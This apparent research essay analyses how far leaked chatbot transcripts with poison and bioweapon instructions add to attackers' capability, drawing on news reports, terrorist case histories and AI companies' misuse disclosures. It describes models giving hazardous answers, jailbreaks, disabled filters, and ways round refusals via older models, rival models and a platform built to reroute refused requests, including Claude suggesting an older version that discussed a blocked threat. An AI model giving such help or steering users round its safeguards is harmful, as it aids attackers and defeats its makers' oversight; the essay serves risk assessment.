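*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on conversations with ordinary users. OpenAI knew of hundreds of people around the world who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and the company said most had asked about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and, according to people familiar with the matter, judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

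This is better evidence of accuracy than the April report in one respect, because the reviewers judged whether the answers were right as well as whether they were frightening. But the newspaper's sources did not say how many exchanges "some" meant, what the questions were, or what standard the reviewers used to mark the answers. Most of the requests concerned poisons, so the accurate answers may have too. Many poisons are simpler to make than a virus and better documented in old books, so a model has more to copy and fewer steps to get wrong.

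The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, even high-school biology students could follow. This describes how easy the answers were to read. Clear instructions can still be wrong, and a beginner is more likely to trust them because they are clear.

At least one account soon dropped the word "some". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database that contains an AI-generated entry on the story, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*. The entry states that the answers "have been verified as accurate", which implies that the reviewers approved all of them. Anyone who relied on it would badly overestimate how often such answers are right.

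#### How selection affects the samples

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety test and which claims that supports. Both newspapers' samples support the claim that chatbots have sometimes given experts or ordinary users hazardous answers that specialists took seriously. Because of how the answers were chosen, the samples do not support any estimate of how often such answers are accurate.

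The transcripts in The New York Times passed through several rounds of selection. Scientists who were already worried about AI decided what to ask, and some of them did this work for AI companies. They kept the conversations that troubled them and shared some of those with the newspaper, which chose what to describe. The newspaper was therefore unlikely to describe a conversation in which the model gave a dull or obviously wrong answer.

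OpenAI's sample began with conversations the company had detected. Its detection methods presumably catch explicit requests more easily than cautious ones, and people who make explicit requests may be less skilled than those who split their questions into innocent-looking parts. Reviewers then looked at the conversations, and somebody told a newspaper about the accurate ones.

Reviewing only the most worrying conversations can make AI-written instructions seem accurate far more often than they are. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for hazardous instructions and 50 of them (5%) get an accurate answer. A company picks the 60 most worrying conversations for review, and experts find that 30 of them contain accurate answers. That is half of the reviewed conversations, ten times the rate among all 1,000.

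Choosing which transcripts to publish can also hide the worst cases. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied many of the transcripts, thought some of his conversations were too dangerous to share. The published examples may therefore be more alarming than typical answers but less alarming than the most harmful ones. A company could estimate the error rate by taking a random sample of all its conversations on hazardous subjects and having specialists check each step, then publish only the totals.

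Typical AI answers may be a poor guide to the accuracy of leaked transcripts, because people are more likely to pass on a transcript that looks impressive or that somebody says has worked. The transcripts in circulation will be better than average if the people sharing them can recognise accuracy, but may be no better if those people are responding only to length and confidence.

### A ten-step example

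A calculation with invented numbers shows how accuracy affects the value of a transcript. Suppose a harmless procedure has ten steps, all of which must go right. At each step the reader needs a correct instruction and must carry it out properly, which happens 97.3% of the time.

People with the internet alone find the correct instruction for a step 85% of the time. The transcript is correct for 90% of steps, and its readers follow it as written. People who also have a live model start from the same transcript but fix 80% of its errors by talking with the model, so their instructions are correct for 98% of steps.

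Multiplying the chances for all ten steps gives:

- internet alone: (0.85 × 0.973)¹⁰, or about 15%
- transcript: (0.90 × 0.973)¹⁰, or about 27%
- transcript and conversation: (0.98 × 0.973)¹⁰, or about 62%

The transcript alone raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points, and the transcript and conversation together raise it by about 47. The transcript therefore accounts for about 24% of the total uplift from AI. If the model begins to refuse after the leak, and no other model will answer, the refusals prevent the rest of the uplift.

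Now suppose the transcript is right 98% of the time and conversation still repairs 80% of its errors. People who only read the transcript succeed 62% of the time, as often as people with a live model did before. Conversation raises this only to 73%, and the transcript now accounts for 81% of the uplift.

| Accuracy of the transcript at each step | Internet alone | Transcript | Transcript and conversation | Transcript's share of the uplift |
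|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 27% | 62% | 24% |
| 95% | 15% | 46% | 69% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% | 62% | 73% | 81% |

In this example, later refusals prevent the success rate from rising by just over 35 percentage points when the transcript is 90% accurate, and by 11 points when it is 98% accurate. As models become more accurate, a leak does more damage and later refusals prevent less of it. At 80% accuracy, people who trusted the transcript would succeed only 8% of the time, about half as often as people who had never seen it.

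#### Skill and repair

Poor hand skills lower every success rate in the table but leave the shares unchanged. If the reader did each step properly only 80% of the time, the three success rates in the first row would fall to about 2%, 4% and 9%, and the transcript would still provide 24% of the uplift. Someone can therefore believe both that a lack of tacit knowledge stops nearly all novices and that a leak gives away most of the help AI could offer them. The shares stay the same only if conversation does not improve the user's technique; if it does, the transcript's share is smaller.

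These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that conversation repairs 80% of errors, which is a guess. The computer-based study of novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) offers some support for a high figure, since they suspected that correcting errors was the main benefit of AI. The wrong materials in the Active Site trial suggest a lower figure, at least for practical work with 2025 models. If conversation repaired only 20% of the errors in a transcript that was 90% accurate, people with a live model would succeed 33% of the time instead of 62%. The transcript's share would rise from 24% to 64%, because the live model would add so little.

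A model may be especially bad at correcting its own mistakes. If it gave a wrong instruction because it learned something false, it will probably repeat the false claim when a user asks about it, and a second model trained on the same papers and websites may make the same claim. Arithmetic errors are easier to correct because the model can redo the calculation.

#### When errors come together

The calculation assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses the same kind of multiplication to explain why so few people completed the whole core sequence of its trial. But the trial's results suggest that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Multiplying the AI group's success rates for the three core tasks gives about 2%, but 5.2% of the group completed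 all three. For the internet group, multiplication gives about 1%, but 6.6% completed all three. The comparison is rough because only nine people across both groups completed all three tasks, but able or persistent participants probably did well throughout.

Errors in a text may cluster too. A model that has learned a procedure well is likely to get most of its steps right, while one that mixes it up with another procedure may get most of them wrong. In the extreme case, every source is either right at all ten steps or wrong at all ten. With the same average accuracy as in the first row of the table, success then rises to 65% with the internet, 68% with the transcript and 75% with conversation. The total uplift from AI falls from 47 percentage points to 10, and the transcript's share of it rises to 38%. The multiplication therefore exaggerates the benefit of AI if errors tend to cluster.

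Readers can reduce errors by comparing the transcript with other sources, as long as those sources make different mistakes. If the internet's errors were unrelated to the transcript's, both would be wrong at only 1.5% of steps. A reader who always knew which one to believe would then succeed 65% of the time, slightly more often than someone with a live model, but a novice would not always know. Models also learn largely from the internet, so when a popular web page is wrong, the transcript may contain the same mistake. Agreement between the two would then reassure the reader without making the step more likely to work.

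People who have copies of the same transcript share all its errors. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole transcript has about a 35% chance of being right. If it is right, about 76% of its readers will succeed. If it isn't, none will unless they find the mistake. The 27% success rate is an average over these two cases. Mistakes in live conversations vary more between users, so a single error is less likely to stop everyone.

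A shared error can protect people until one capable reader finds it and circulates a corrected version. In this example, later readers of that version would see their chance of success rise to 76% without any help from a live model.

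## What attackers have gained from manuals, tutors and chatbots

Before chatbots, would-be attackers had manuals and sometimes teachers. A few made powerful bombs using written sources and their own experiments. Biological weapons proved much harder, and the best-resourced group known to have tried them failed even though it had scientists among its members. There are too few documented cases of attackers using chatbots to show whether AI changes this, but in the most detailed ones people went back to the model many times.

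### Explosives

Written sources have been enough for some bombers. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh, a former American soldier, destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. According to *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’* (Stenersen, 2013), he reportedly picked up ideas from far-right literature and experimented on an abandoned farm. The Norwegian bomber of 2011, who also taught himself, claimed to have spent 200 hours finding and studying instructions before he made anything.

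Dhiren Barot, a member of al-Qaeda in Britain, spent months planning an attack using books, scientific articles and manuals from the local library and the internet. Stenersen considers his plan viable, although the police arrested him before he could carry it out. She concludes that a dedicated person who can absorb and analyse information does not need jihadist manuals, let alone a teacher.

Scholars disagree about how many people fit that description. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputes the common view that terrorists can train online without camps or practice. He separates *techne*, abstract technical knowledge, from *mētis*, practical knowledge that comes from experience, which roughly matches the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Conway, Parker and Looney report that many academics think jihadist online magazines help attackers, while sceptics reply that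 bomb-making takes hands-on training and that online recipes contain many errors.

In the 1990s al-Qaeda began writing down its fighters' experience, but it kept teaching bomb-making in its Afghan camps. Stenersen describes a recruit already experienced with explosives who still took lessons from two of the group's experts, then taught others and wrote a 400-page manual. The camps also let al-Qaeda indoctrinate and approve recruits, so their existence does not prove that the manuals were inadequate.

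A teacher can also reject a bad plan, which a written recipe cannot do. In 2001 Jose Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, proposed building a nuclear bomb from recipes he had found on the internet, and a senior planner told him to carry out a conventional attack instead. A chatbot might not have rejected Padilla's plan, since in Anthropic's trial of attack planning Claude Mythos Preview developed several unworkable ideas without challenging them.

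Attackers who look for a teacher risk being caught, however. In 2004 and 2005, three men in Ohio collected videos, a slide show and manuals on explosives but could not judge how good they were. One of them wanted to train recruits with a video that Stenersen thinks was too advanced for beginners. They turned for help to a former special forces soldier who was working undercover for the FBI, and a court later convicted all three. Someone who questions a chatbot on its maker's computers runs a similar risk, because the company may notice the conversation and report it, while reading a saved file alerts nobody.

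### An online course with an instructor

Stenersen's main case is a beginners' course on explosives and poisons that someone calling himself Adnan Shukri opened on 20 April 2011 on Shumukh al-Islam, a jihadist web forum. He said he was passing on lessons from a more senior instructor, whose manuals already circulated widely. Over the next month he posted ten lessons, set homework, and answered questions in public and by private message. After two weeks he announced that the senior instructor had lost internet access, and carried on alone. On 21 May he disappeared, and the course stopped early in its second part, leaving a set of saved pages.

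Few people took part seriously. The forum had more than 19,000 views by November, but only 58 members posted, nine of them more than ten times, and six answered the exam. The students were anonymous, so Stenersen could not find out what any of them did afterwards. The course shows that beginners wanted a teacher, but it doesn't show whether having one helped them build a bomb.

She argues that the chance to interact was a greater strength of the forum than its technical content. A course could attract people who did not know where to start and were less dedicated than self-taught bombers, who had the patience to do their own research. AI likewise seemed most useful in the early steps of the Active Site trial.

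Stenersen considers dependence on one or two instructors the main weakness of such courses, because interest fades when the instructors stop contributing. A chatbot does not have this weakness, since it can teach any number of people at any hour for as long as its maker lets it answer.

Once Shukri had gone, the thread became something like a leaked transcript, because newcomers could read the lessons and his answers to other students but could no longer ask him anything. The thread gained only about 2,100 views between November 2011 and February 2013. Readers may have lost interest because nobody was teaching, or because the thread was old. The count also leaves out anyone who had saved a copy.

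Jihadists have mostly relied on fixed material. *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* describes self-study as their most common way of learning online, and interaction as a potentially powerful method they have not fully exploited. It adds that better teaching material has made self-study easier, particularly for people acting alone. Jihadists may prefer self-study as much because they fear informers as because the material is good.

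### Chemical agents and bacteria

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, so the two efforts can be compared within one organisation. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarises its findings on the biological programme.

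By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, but he lacked practical knowledge of bacteria. Another senior member was a medical doctor. They could read scientific papers, and Danzig and colleagues suspect they were trying to follow published research. Bleek thinks that task was almost certainly beyond them. They could consult one another, but secrecy made it risky to ask outside specialists.

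The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The cult first tried to produce a bacterial toxin, and released large amounts of the product even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects. It later tried anthrax bacteria, also without causing any known human illness. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign of how hard mass-casualty bioterrorism is.

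The leading chemist in the cult's chemical programme had a master's degree in organic chemistry, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The cult made the nerve agent sarin and used it to try to kill judges. The judges survived, but Fox News' *Study* reports that eight people died in a nearby apartment building. In March 1995 the cult released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders' *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig and colleagues, quoted by the national security website Lawfare, judged that the programme was even more capable than the underground attack suggested.

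CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation for the difference. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, an accurate transcript could be very useful to a trained chemist and much less useful to a biologist who has never worked with the organism. Continued assistance would then add less in chemistry than in biology, at least for people with the right training.

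This is only one organisation, and Bleek cautions against generalising from such an odd case. He blames the biological failures as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the work, and thinks a later group might be more competent. The chemical programme also had failures, including attempts to assassinate people with other agents.

In some ways the cult was the kind of user that Anthropic now worries about, with money, equipment and some scientific training but little access to the right specialists. Bleek lists several obstacles, any one of which could have stopped the biological programme. A document that solved the first would have left the others, though a model that answered questions throughout might have solved more of them. But advice would have been of little use to a cult that ignored its clearest warning, the healthy mice, and released a weapon without checking that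 it worked.

Even so, persistence can make up for some incompetence. Danzig compared repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which a group can pull the trigger on many empty chambers before it reaches a loaded one.

### Toxins and contagious viruses

People have tried to make ricin, a plant toxin, much more often than they have tried to use bacteria. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced crude and very impure toxin. Nearly all of these cases predate chatbots, so a plotter who uses AI and still makes a crude product has done no better than earlier plotters did without it.

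The record of attacks contains almost no evidence about contagious viruses. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, and neither does the toxin that Aum tried to make. Bleek counts only one other non-state effort of this kind, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory, who would not have needed a manual or a tutor. The plant at Stepnogorsk belonged to the Soviet state and was producing anthrax, not a virus. The laboratory trials are therefore better evidence about viruses, even though nobody in them was trying to build a weapon.

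### The Gujarat arrest and other plots

The best-known case of a suspected attacker using a chatbot for help with a toxin is in India. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that anti-terrorism police in the state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor on 7 November 2025 and accused him of trying to make ricin for Islamic State. The New York Times dates the arrest to August. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-assisted Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online.

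The doctor had other sources of help. An official told ThePrint that he was in contact with a handler abroad, and the outlet notes that poisons such as ricin are common in the literature of the Islamic State branch he allegedly worked for. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) also describes the accused as working under foreign handlers. None of these accounts makes clear whether the handlers gave technical advice or only money, weapons and orders.

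The public accounts also don't establish whether he asked ChatGPT once or returned with follow-up questions. An official told ThePrint that the process "seemed to be perfect" but was unfinished, and that the police did not yet know how pure the product was. A medical degree would have helped him understand written instructions, with or without AI. The case shows that a suspected attacker thought a chatbot was worth consulting, but there is no sign yet that the chatbot helped him get further than earlier ricin plotters. Chavda (2026) reported in *અમદાવાદ* that a court refused him bail in August 2026. The charges remain allegations.

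Three days after the Gujarat arrest, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people, by the prosecutors' count. Shrivastava (2026), in *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*, reports that one of the accused had searched YouTube and ChatGPT for how to make a rocket. The group allegedly built rockets and tested them in a forest. The questions were about the rockets, not the car bomb, so headlines about AI and the bombing can mislead. Another member of the group had also researched the rockets and given guidance, so the AI was at most one source among several.

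Two American bombings in 2025 also involved chatbots. Police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel that January had asked ChatGPT about explosives. After a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May, a federal complaint described the bomber's questions to an AI chat program. The complaint also accused another man of supplying him with chemicals and joining him in experiments, so it is hard to attribute the bombing to the chatbot. Both bombers used simple explosive devices of a kind that people could already make without AI.

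In these cases, people used chatbots in addition to videos, written instructions and human contacts. Too little is public about any of the cases to say what would have happened without the chatbot, so they do not show that chatbots were useless.

### Anthropic's cases of repeated use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail because the company could examine the users' activity. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six connected with conventional weapons and five with biology. Anthropic included the biologists' work because other people could use it to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and does not allege that the biologists themselves intended harm.

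| User | How they used Claude | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Wrote guidance software over many sessions | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Drone developers in Russia | Wrote and tested control software from mid-May 2026 | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards |
| Military researcher in China | Worked through 12 versions of software for attacking air defences | A suite of about 16 modules |
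| Bird flu researcher | Exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | Early research plans and help with analysis |
| Poxvirus researcher | Drafted a document in about an hour | A complete grant application |

In the clearest example of troubleshooting, the Yemeni developers went back to Claude within hours of the failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong. A leaked transcript could have included a list of common causes of failure, but not an analysis of this one. Anthropic does not report whether Claude found the cause, and has no evidence that the group went on to field a working weapon. The case therefore illustrates why people want continued assistance, but is weaker evidence of how much they gain from it.

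Claude mainly replaced human software engineers. It may have been unusually good at this because software can be tested quickly and a model can write the code itself, whereas a person has to carry out its advice in a laboratory. The people in the weapons-development cases also already had relevant expertise and hardware, so their experience is better evidence about skilled teams than about novices.

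By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni accounts, the developers had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude and that Anthropic cannot take back. Unlike a transcript, the toolkit can produce new results from new inputs, though only for the kinds of question they designed it to handle. Repeated access can therefore leave people with lasting tools as well as saved answers.

The bird flu researcher had far more exchanges with Claude than a single saved conversation would contain, but Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical. The company's filters had blocked the most dangerous subjects on its stronger models, so the researcher worked with weaker ones. The number of messages is a poor measure of uplift when the model can't do expert work. Anthropic was also judging its own safeguards, and nobody outside the company has been able to check its estimate.

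The poxvirus grant application is closer to the kind of help that a transcript can preserve. In about an hour, Claude drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design and contingency plans. The researcher could keep the document and work from it without asking Claude again. However, a plan written for a grant committee is not a tested protocol, and the laboratory already had specialist facilities. Claude may have saved the laboratory's staff a lot of writing without enabling them to do anything new.

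In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The applicants used a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developers set up another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

The two remaining biology cases concerned venoms and toxins. The users described mostly medical aims, and the filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so frequent use of a model for biology is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

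### Which cases come to light

The cases of McVeigh and the Norwegian bomber show that people can teach themselves to build a bomb, but not how often they succeed. Those who succeed usually become known, as do many whom the police catch, but people who read a manual, fail a few times and give up rarely do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to make a weapon from written instructions. Two succeed, the police arrest eight, and the other 990 give up unnoticed. The public record then contains ten cases and a success rate of 20%, although the true rate is 0.2%.

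Arrests can bias the record in the opposite direction. Plotters who make mistakes are easier to catch, so court cases may overrepresent incompetent people. An early arrest also hides what a competent plotter would have achieved. It is unclear whether the Gujarat doctor would have improved his crude, unfinished product with another month of questions.

Failed biological attacks are particularly easy to miss because nobody falls ill. Aum's releases of bacterial material attracted little attention at the time. Neighbours complained of a smell in 1993 and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack in 1995. If the cult's chemists had also failed, its biological programme might still be unknown.

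Live conversations with a model are also easier to detect than leaked transcripts. The company that runs the model may keep a record of a conversation, notice warning signs in it and give it to the police. Anthropic, for example, can search its own users' activity, but it cannot see who reads a leaked transcript. A transcript saved on a laptop looks like any other document and may no longer carry the name of the model that wrote it.

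Suppose 50 plotters use a live model and 50 use leaked transcripts. If investigators discover the AI help in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, they will count 40 cases of live help and 10 of leaked text, although the two were equally common. None of the plots described here clearly involved a transcript of someone else's conversation, but with detection this uneven, that is only weak evidence that attackers don't use leaked transcripts. Investigators could learn more by checking whether the AI-written documents on a suspect's devices match any conversation in the suspect's own accounts.

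## What later refusals can still prevent

A company cannot take back hazardous answers that people have already copied, but it can stop its models from answering the next question. The view that this prevents most of the harm rests on four premises:

1. Leaked text is rarely enough on its own.
2. The people who have it will need more answers, and those answers would help them.
3. The answers have to come from a model whose maker can refuse.
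4. The refusals hold.

Each premise is true only for some people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people seriously try to use a leaked transcript. The transcript alone is enough for 10 of them, another 50 would succeed if they got more answers, and the other 940 would fail either way. Of the 50, 25 can get the answers elsewhere, and refusals stop 20 of the other 25. Refusals therefore stop 20 of the 60 people who could have succeeded, or a third. If nobody could get answers elsewhere and refusals were just as reliable, they would stop 40, or two thirds.

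### When the text is enough

A transcript is most likely to be enough when the weapon is simple, such as the bombs that people have taught themselves to build from manuals. Later refusals prevent nothing in these cases, although the transcript may also add little to the manuals.

Skilled readers can also manage with less help. Jens Kuhn, one of the experts who reviewed the scientists' chatbot conversations, told The New York Times that a major problem for experienced people is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making it. Someone in that position may be missing only one idea, which they could find in a transcript as well as in a conversation.

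Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same argument more generally in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. He agrees with Anthropic that prolonged help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but thinks a single exchange could remove the only obstacle someone faces.

A leaked transcript is most likely to be enough for people who were already close to succeeding, because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge. If a transcript has an independent 70% chance of filling each gap, someone with one gap has a 70% chance of getting everything they need, and someone with five gaps has a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

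Leaked transcripts also become more useful as models become more accurate, so later refusals can prevent less. But even the protocols that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview needed a lot of correction.

### Whether more answers would help

Someone whose experiment has failed could obviously use a model that can diagnose failures. It is less clear that novices benefit, since heavier use of the models did not clearly help people in the Active Site trial.

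If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, further answers from an AI mainly help people who already have some laboratory training, so refusals matter most when those people ask.

As AI models get better at troubleshooting, refusing follow-up questions can prevent more harm because the answers would be more useful. But better models also write more accurate instructions, so someone with a leaked transcript needs fewer answers. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. When a task has many steps that depend on local conditions, even a perfect protocol leaves many questions unanswered.

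### What the companies designed their safeguards to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their biological safeguards mainly to stop people who would need help over a long period. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which introduced the company's stronger safeguards in May 2025, describes their purpose as preventing help with "extended, end-to-end" work on weapons. The company was not trying to withhold single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent.

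Its main concern was what it calls a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for most questions on a subject. A safeguards report from the same month says Anthropic worried most about jailbreaks that produce detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that a jailbreak would be of little use to a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon if it worked only briefly or made the model's answers worse. Making such a weapon takes months, so a non-expert would probably have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months.

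Anthropic admitted that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, much as the reader of a leaked transcript would. It argued that its filters would still reduce this risk, because they are meant to block brief help too, but it had less confidence in them against this threat.

OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse websites and carry out tasks. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran's commentary for the security organisation NTI, reports that OpenAI expected misuse to require weeks or months of questions, so it concentrated on detecting prolonged patterns of malicious use instead of trying to block every dangerous question.

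The system sorts individual requests into three levels. It immediately blocks direct requests for help with biological weapons, usually gives only general answers to questions with both dangerous and legitimate uses, and answers basic science questions more freely. Both companies' safeguards can therefore stop a single disclosure, but the companies prioritize preventing sustained help.

#### How they treat a leak

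These safeguards do not deal directly with text that has already leaked. Anthropic's February report lists eight ways someone might get help despite the safeguards, one of which the company redacted. The other seven all involve getting answers from a working model rather than from a saved copy of someone else's answers.

An incident Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 gives some idea of how it judges a leak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for about 50,000 outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later used another model to search the contractors' conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

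Anthropic concluded that the incident was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is a good reason to doubt that the contractors themselves got sustained help, but it is less reassuring about copies of the transcripts, because one request can produce a long document. The scientist who asked Google's Deep Research for a virus protocol received 8,000 words.

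The company also now thinks it should have rated the risk from its models "low" in February, rather than "very low".

### Other sources of answers

Refusals prevent only the help that people cannot get elsewhere. In the ten-step example, a live model repaired 80% of the errors in a transcript that was 90% accurate. If a reader it refuses can use a weaker model that repairs only half of the errors, the reader's chance of success is 46%. The refusals then prevent a rise of about 17 percentage points, instead of the 35 they would prevent if the reader had no other model.

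#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to control, because nobody can withdraw them. Teran adds in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in biology in late 2026, but there are estimates for other abilities. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that the research group Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at about four months, using a generous definition of catching up. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

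OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, tested how dangerous the company's open-weight model could become if someone trained it for biological misuse. Even after this training, the model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier. More recently, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 5 on Joshua Quick's question about a laboratory method, but one question is little evidence of how the models compare in biology generally.

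If the gap in biology is also four to seven months, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are about as capable in biology as the closed models of May to August. Closed models had outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test by April. Open-weight models could be less capable than this estimate suggests, because developers can leave hazardous biology out of a model's training. Anthropic removed some of this data from its training and thinks this somewhat reduced its model's abilities.

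When open models trail closed ones by a few months, refusals mostly delay help rather than deny it permanently. Each better closed model restarts the delay, so refusals can keep holding back whatever the newest closed models do better than open ones. A delay of a few months may also be long enough to disrupt an attempt already under way.

#### Older models and rival companies

A company can undermine its own refusals by leaving older models available. Kevin Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to stop it from discussing a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper asked Claude about the threat, it refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which discussed the threat in some detail. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the company had done this intentionally, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

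Anthropic's trials of attack planning partly support her. In results that Anthropic republished in February 2026, plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 42% for those using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% for those with only the internet. Sonnet 4 still provided a little under half of Opus 4's gain over the internet alone. At that time, Sonnet 4 had been trained to refuse harmful requests but did not have the stronger real-time filters. Anthropic thought that even unrestricted access to its weaker models would add little catastrophic risk.

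Someone refused by one company can also try another. If five companies each independently blocked 90% of hazardous requests, a person who tried all five would get at least one answer 41% of the time. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case was set up to use a rival's model when Claude would refuse. Anthropic also found that the Chinese military researcher was running a separate model on an internal network, which banning the researcher's Claude accounts could not shut down.

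Human experts can also answer questions, and some have knowledge that isn't in any model. But an expert may ask why someone wants to know, or report them to the police.

A reader can show the leaked text to any of these models or people and ask what is wrong with it. Correcting a procedure may be easier than writing one, so a model too weak to produce good instructions could still be a useful substitute for one that refuses, if the reader already has the transcript. But it could also miss the transcript's mistakes or add new ones, and a novice might not notice.

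### How well the refusals hold

AI companies acknowledge that refusals sometimes fail. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it wrote that they would "almost certainly not be perfect". The company pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they find.

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its new filters. It had fixed all but the most recent of those that testers had reported privately, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. Mowshowitz points out that Britain's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even the institute finds them all.

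Companies use several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, another can still work. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its outer filters and found that it rarely refused requests on one hazardous task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout the tests, and OpenAI fixed the problem before releasing the model to the public.

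Anthropic also argues that people who get past its filters often receive worse answers. This protection may be weakening, since Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest Claude model they tested lost much less ability this way than a weaker one did.

Imperfect refusals are better at preventing a long series of answers than at preventing a leak. Suppose a filter blocks each hazardous question with a 95% chance, independently of the others. Someone who asks 30 different questions has a 79% chance of getting at least one answer, but will get only one or two on average. One answer may be enough to create a worrying transcript, but a person who needs all 30 would typically still lack most of them.

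Real failures are more clustered than this. A universal jailbreak can open up most of a subject until the company fixes it, and a filter that is accidentally off blocks nothing. Someone who finds such a gap may be able to ask many questions before it closes.

### New transcripts and persistent users

Refusals can prevent newer and better transcripts even when an old one is circulating. The benefit could be large, since in the ten-step example, readers of a 98%-accurate transcript succeed more than twice as often as readers of a 90%-accurate one.

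Refusals also make it harder to improve the old transcript. If a model explains why one reader's attempt failed, that reader can add the explanation to the transcript and pass it on. Over time the transcript could become a troubleshooting guide based on many people's failed attempts. If the model refuses, readers have to find the corrections some other way.

People who keep asking questions also give a company more chances to notice them. If a company has a 2% chance of detecting each hazardous exchange, it has about a 64% chance of detecting someone who has 50 of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). It cannot detect someone who reads a saved file or runs an open-weight model at home.

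The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, which the law did not require. Suspension could stop the users from asking more questions through those accounts, but those who had already received step-by-step guides could keep them. In effect, these users lost continued assistance through those accounts but still had a transcript. Without a report to the police, there was also less to stop them from continuing elsewhere.

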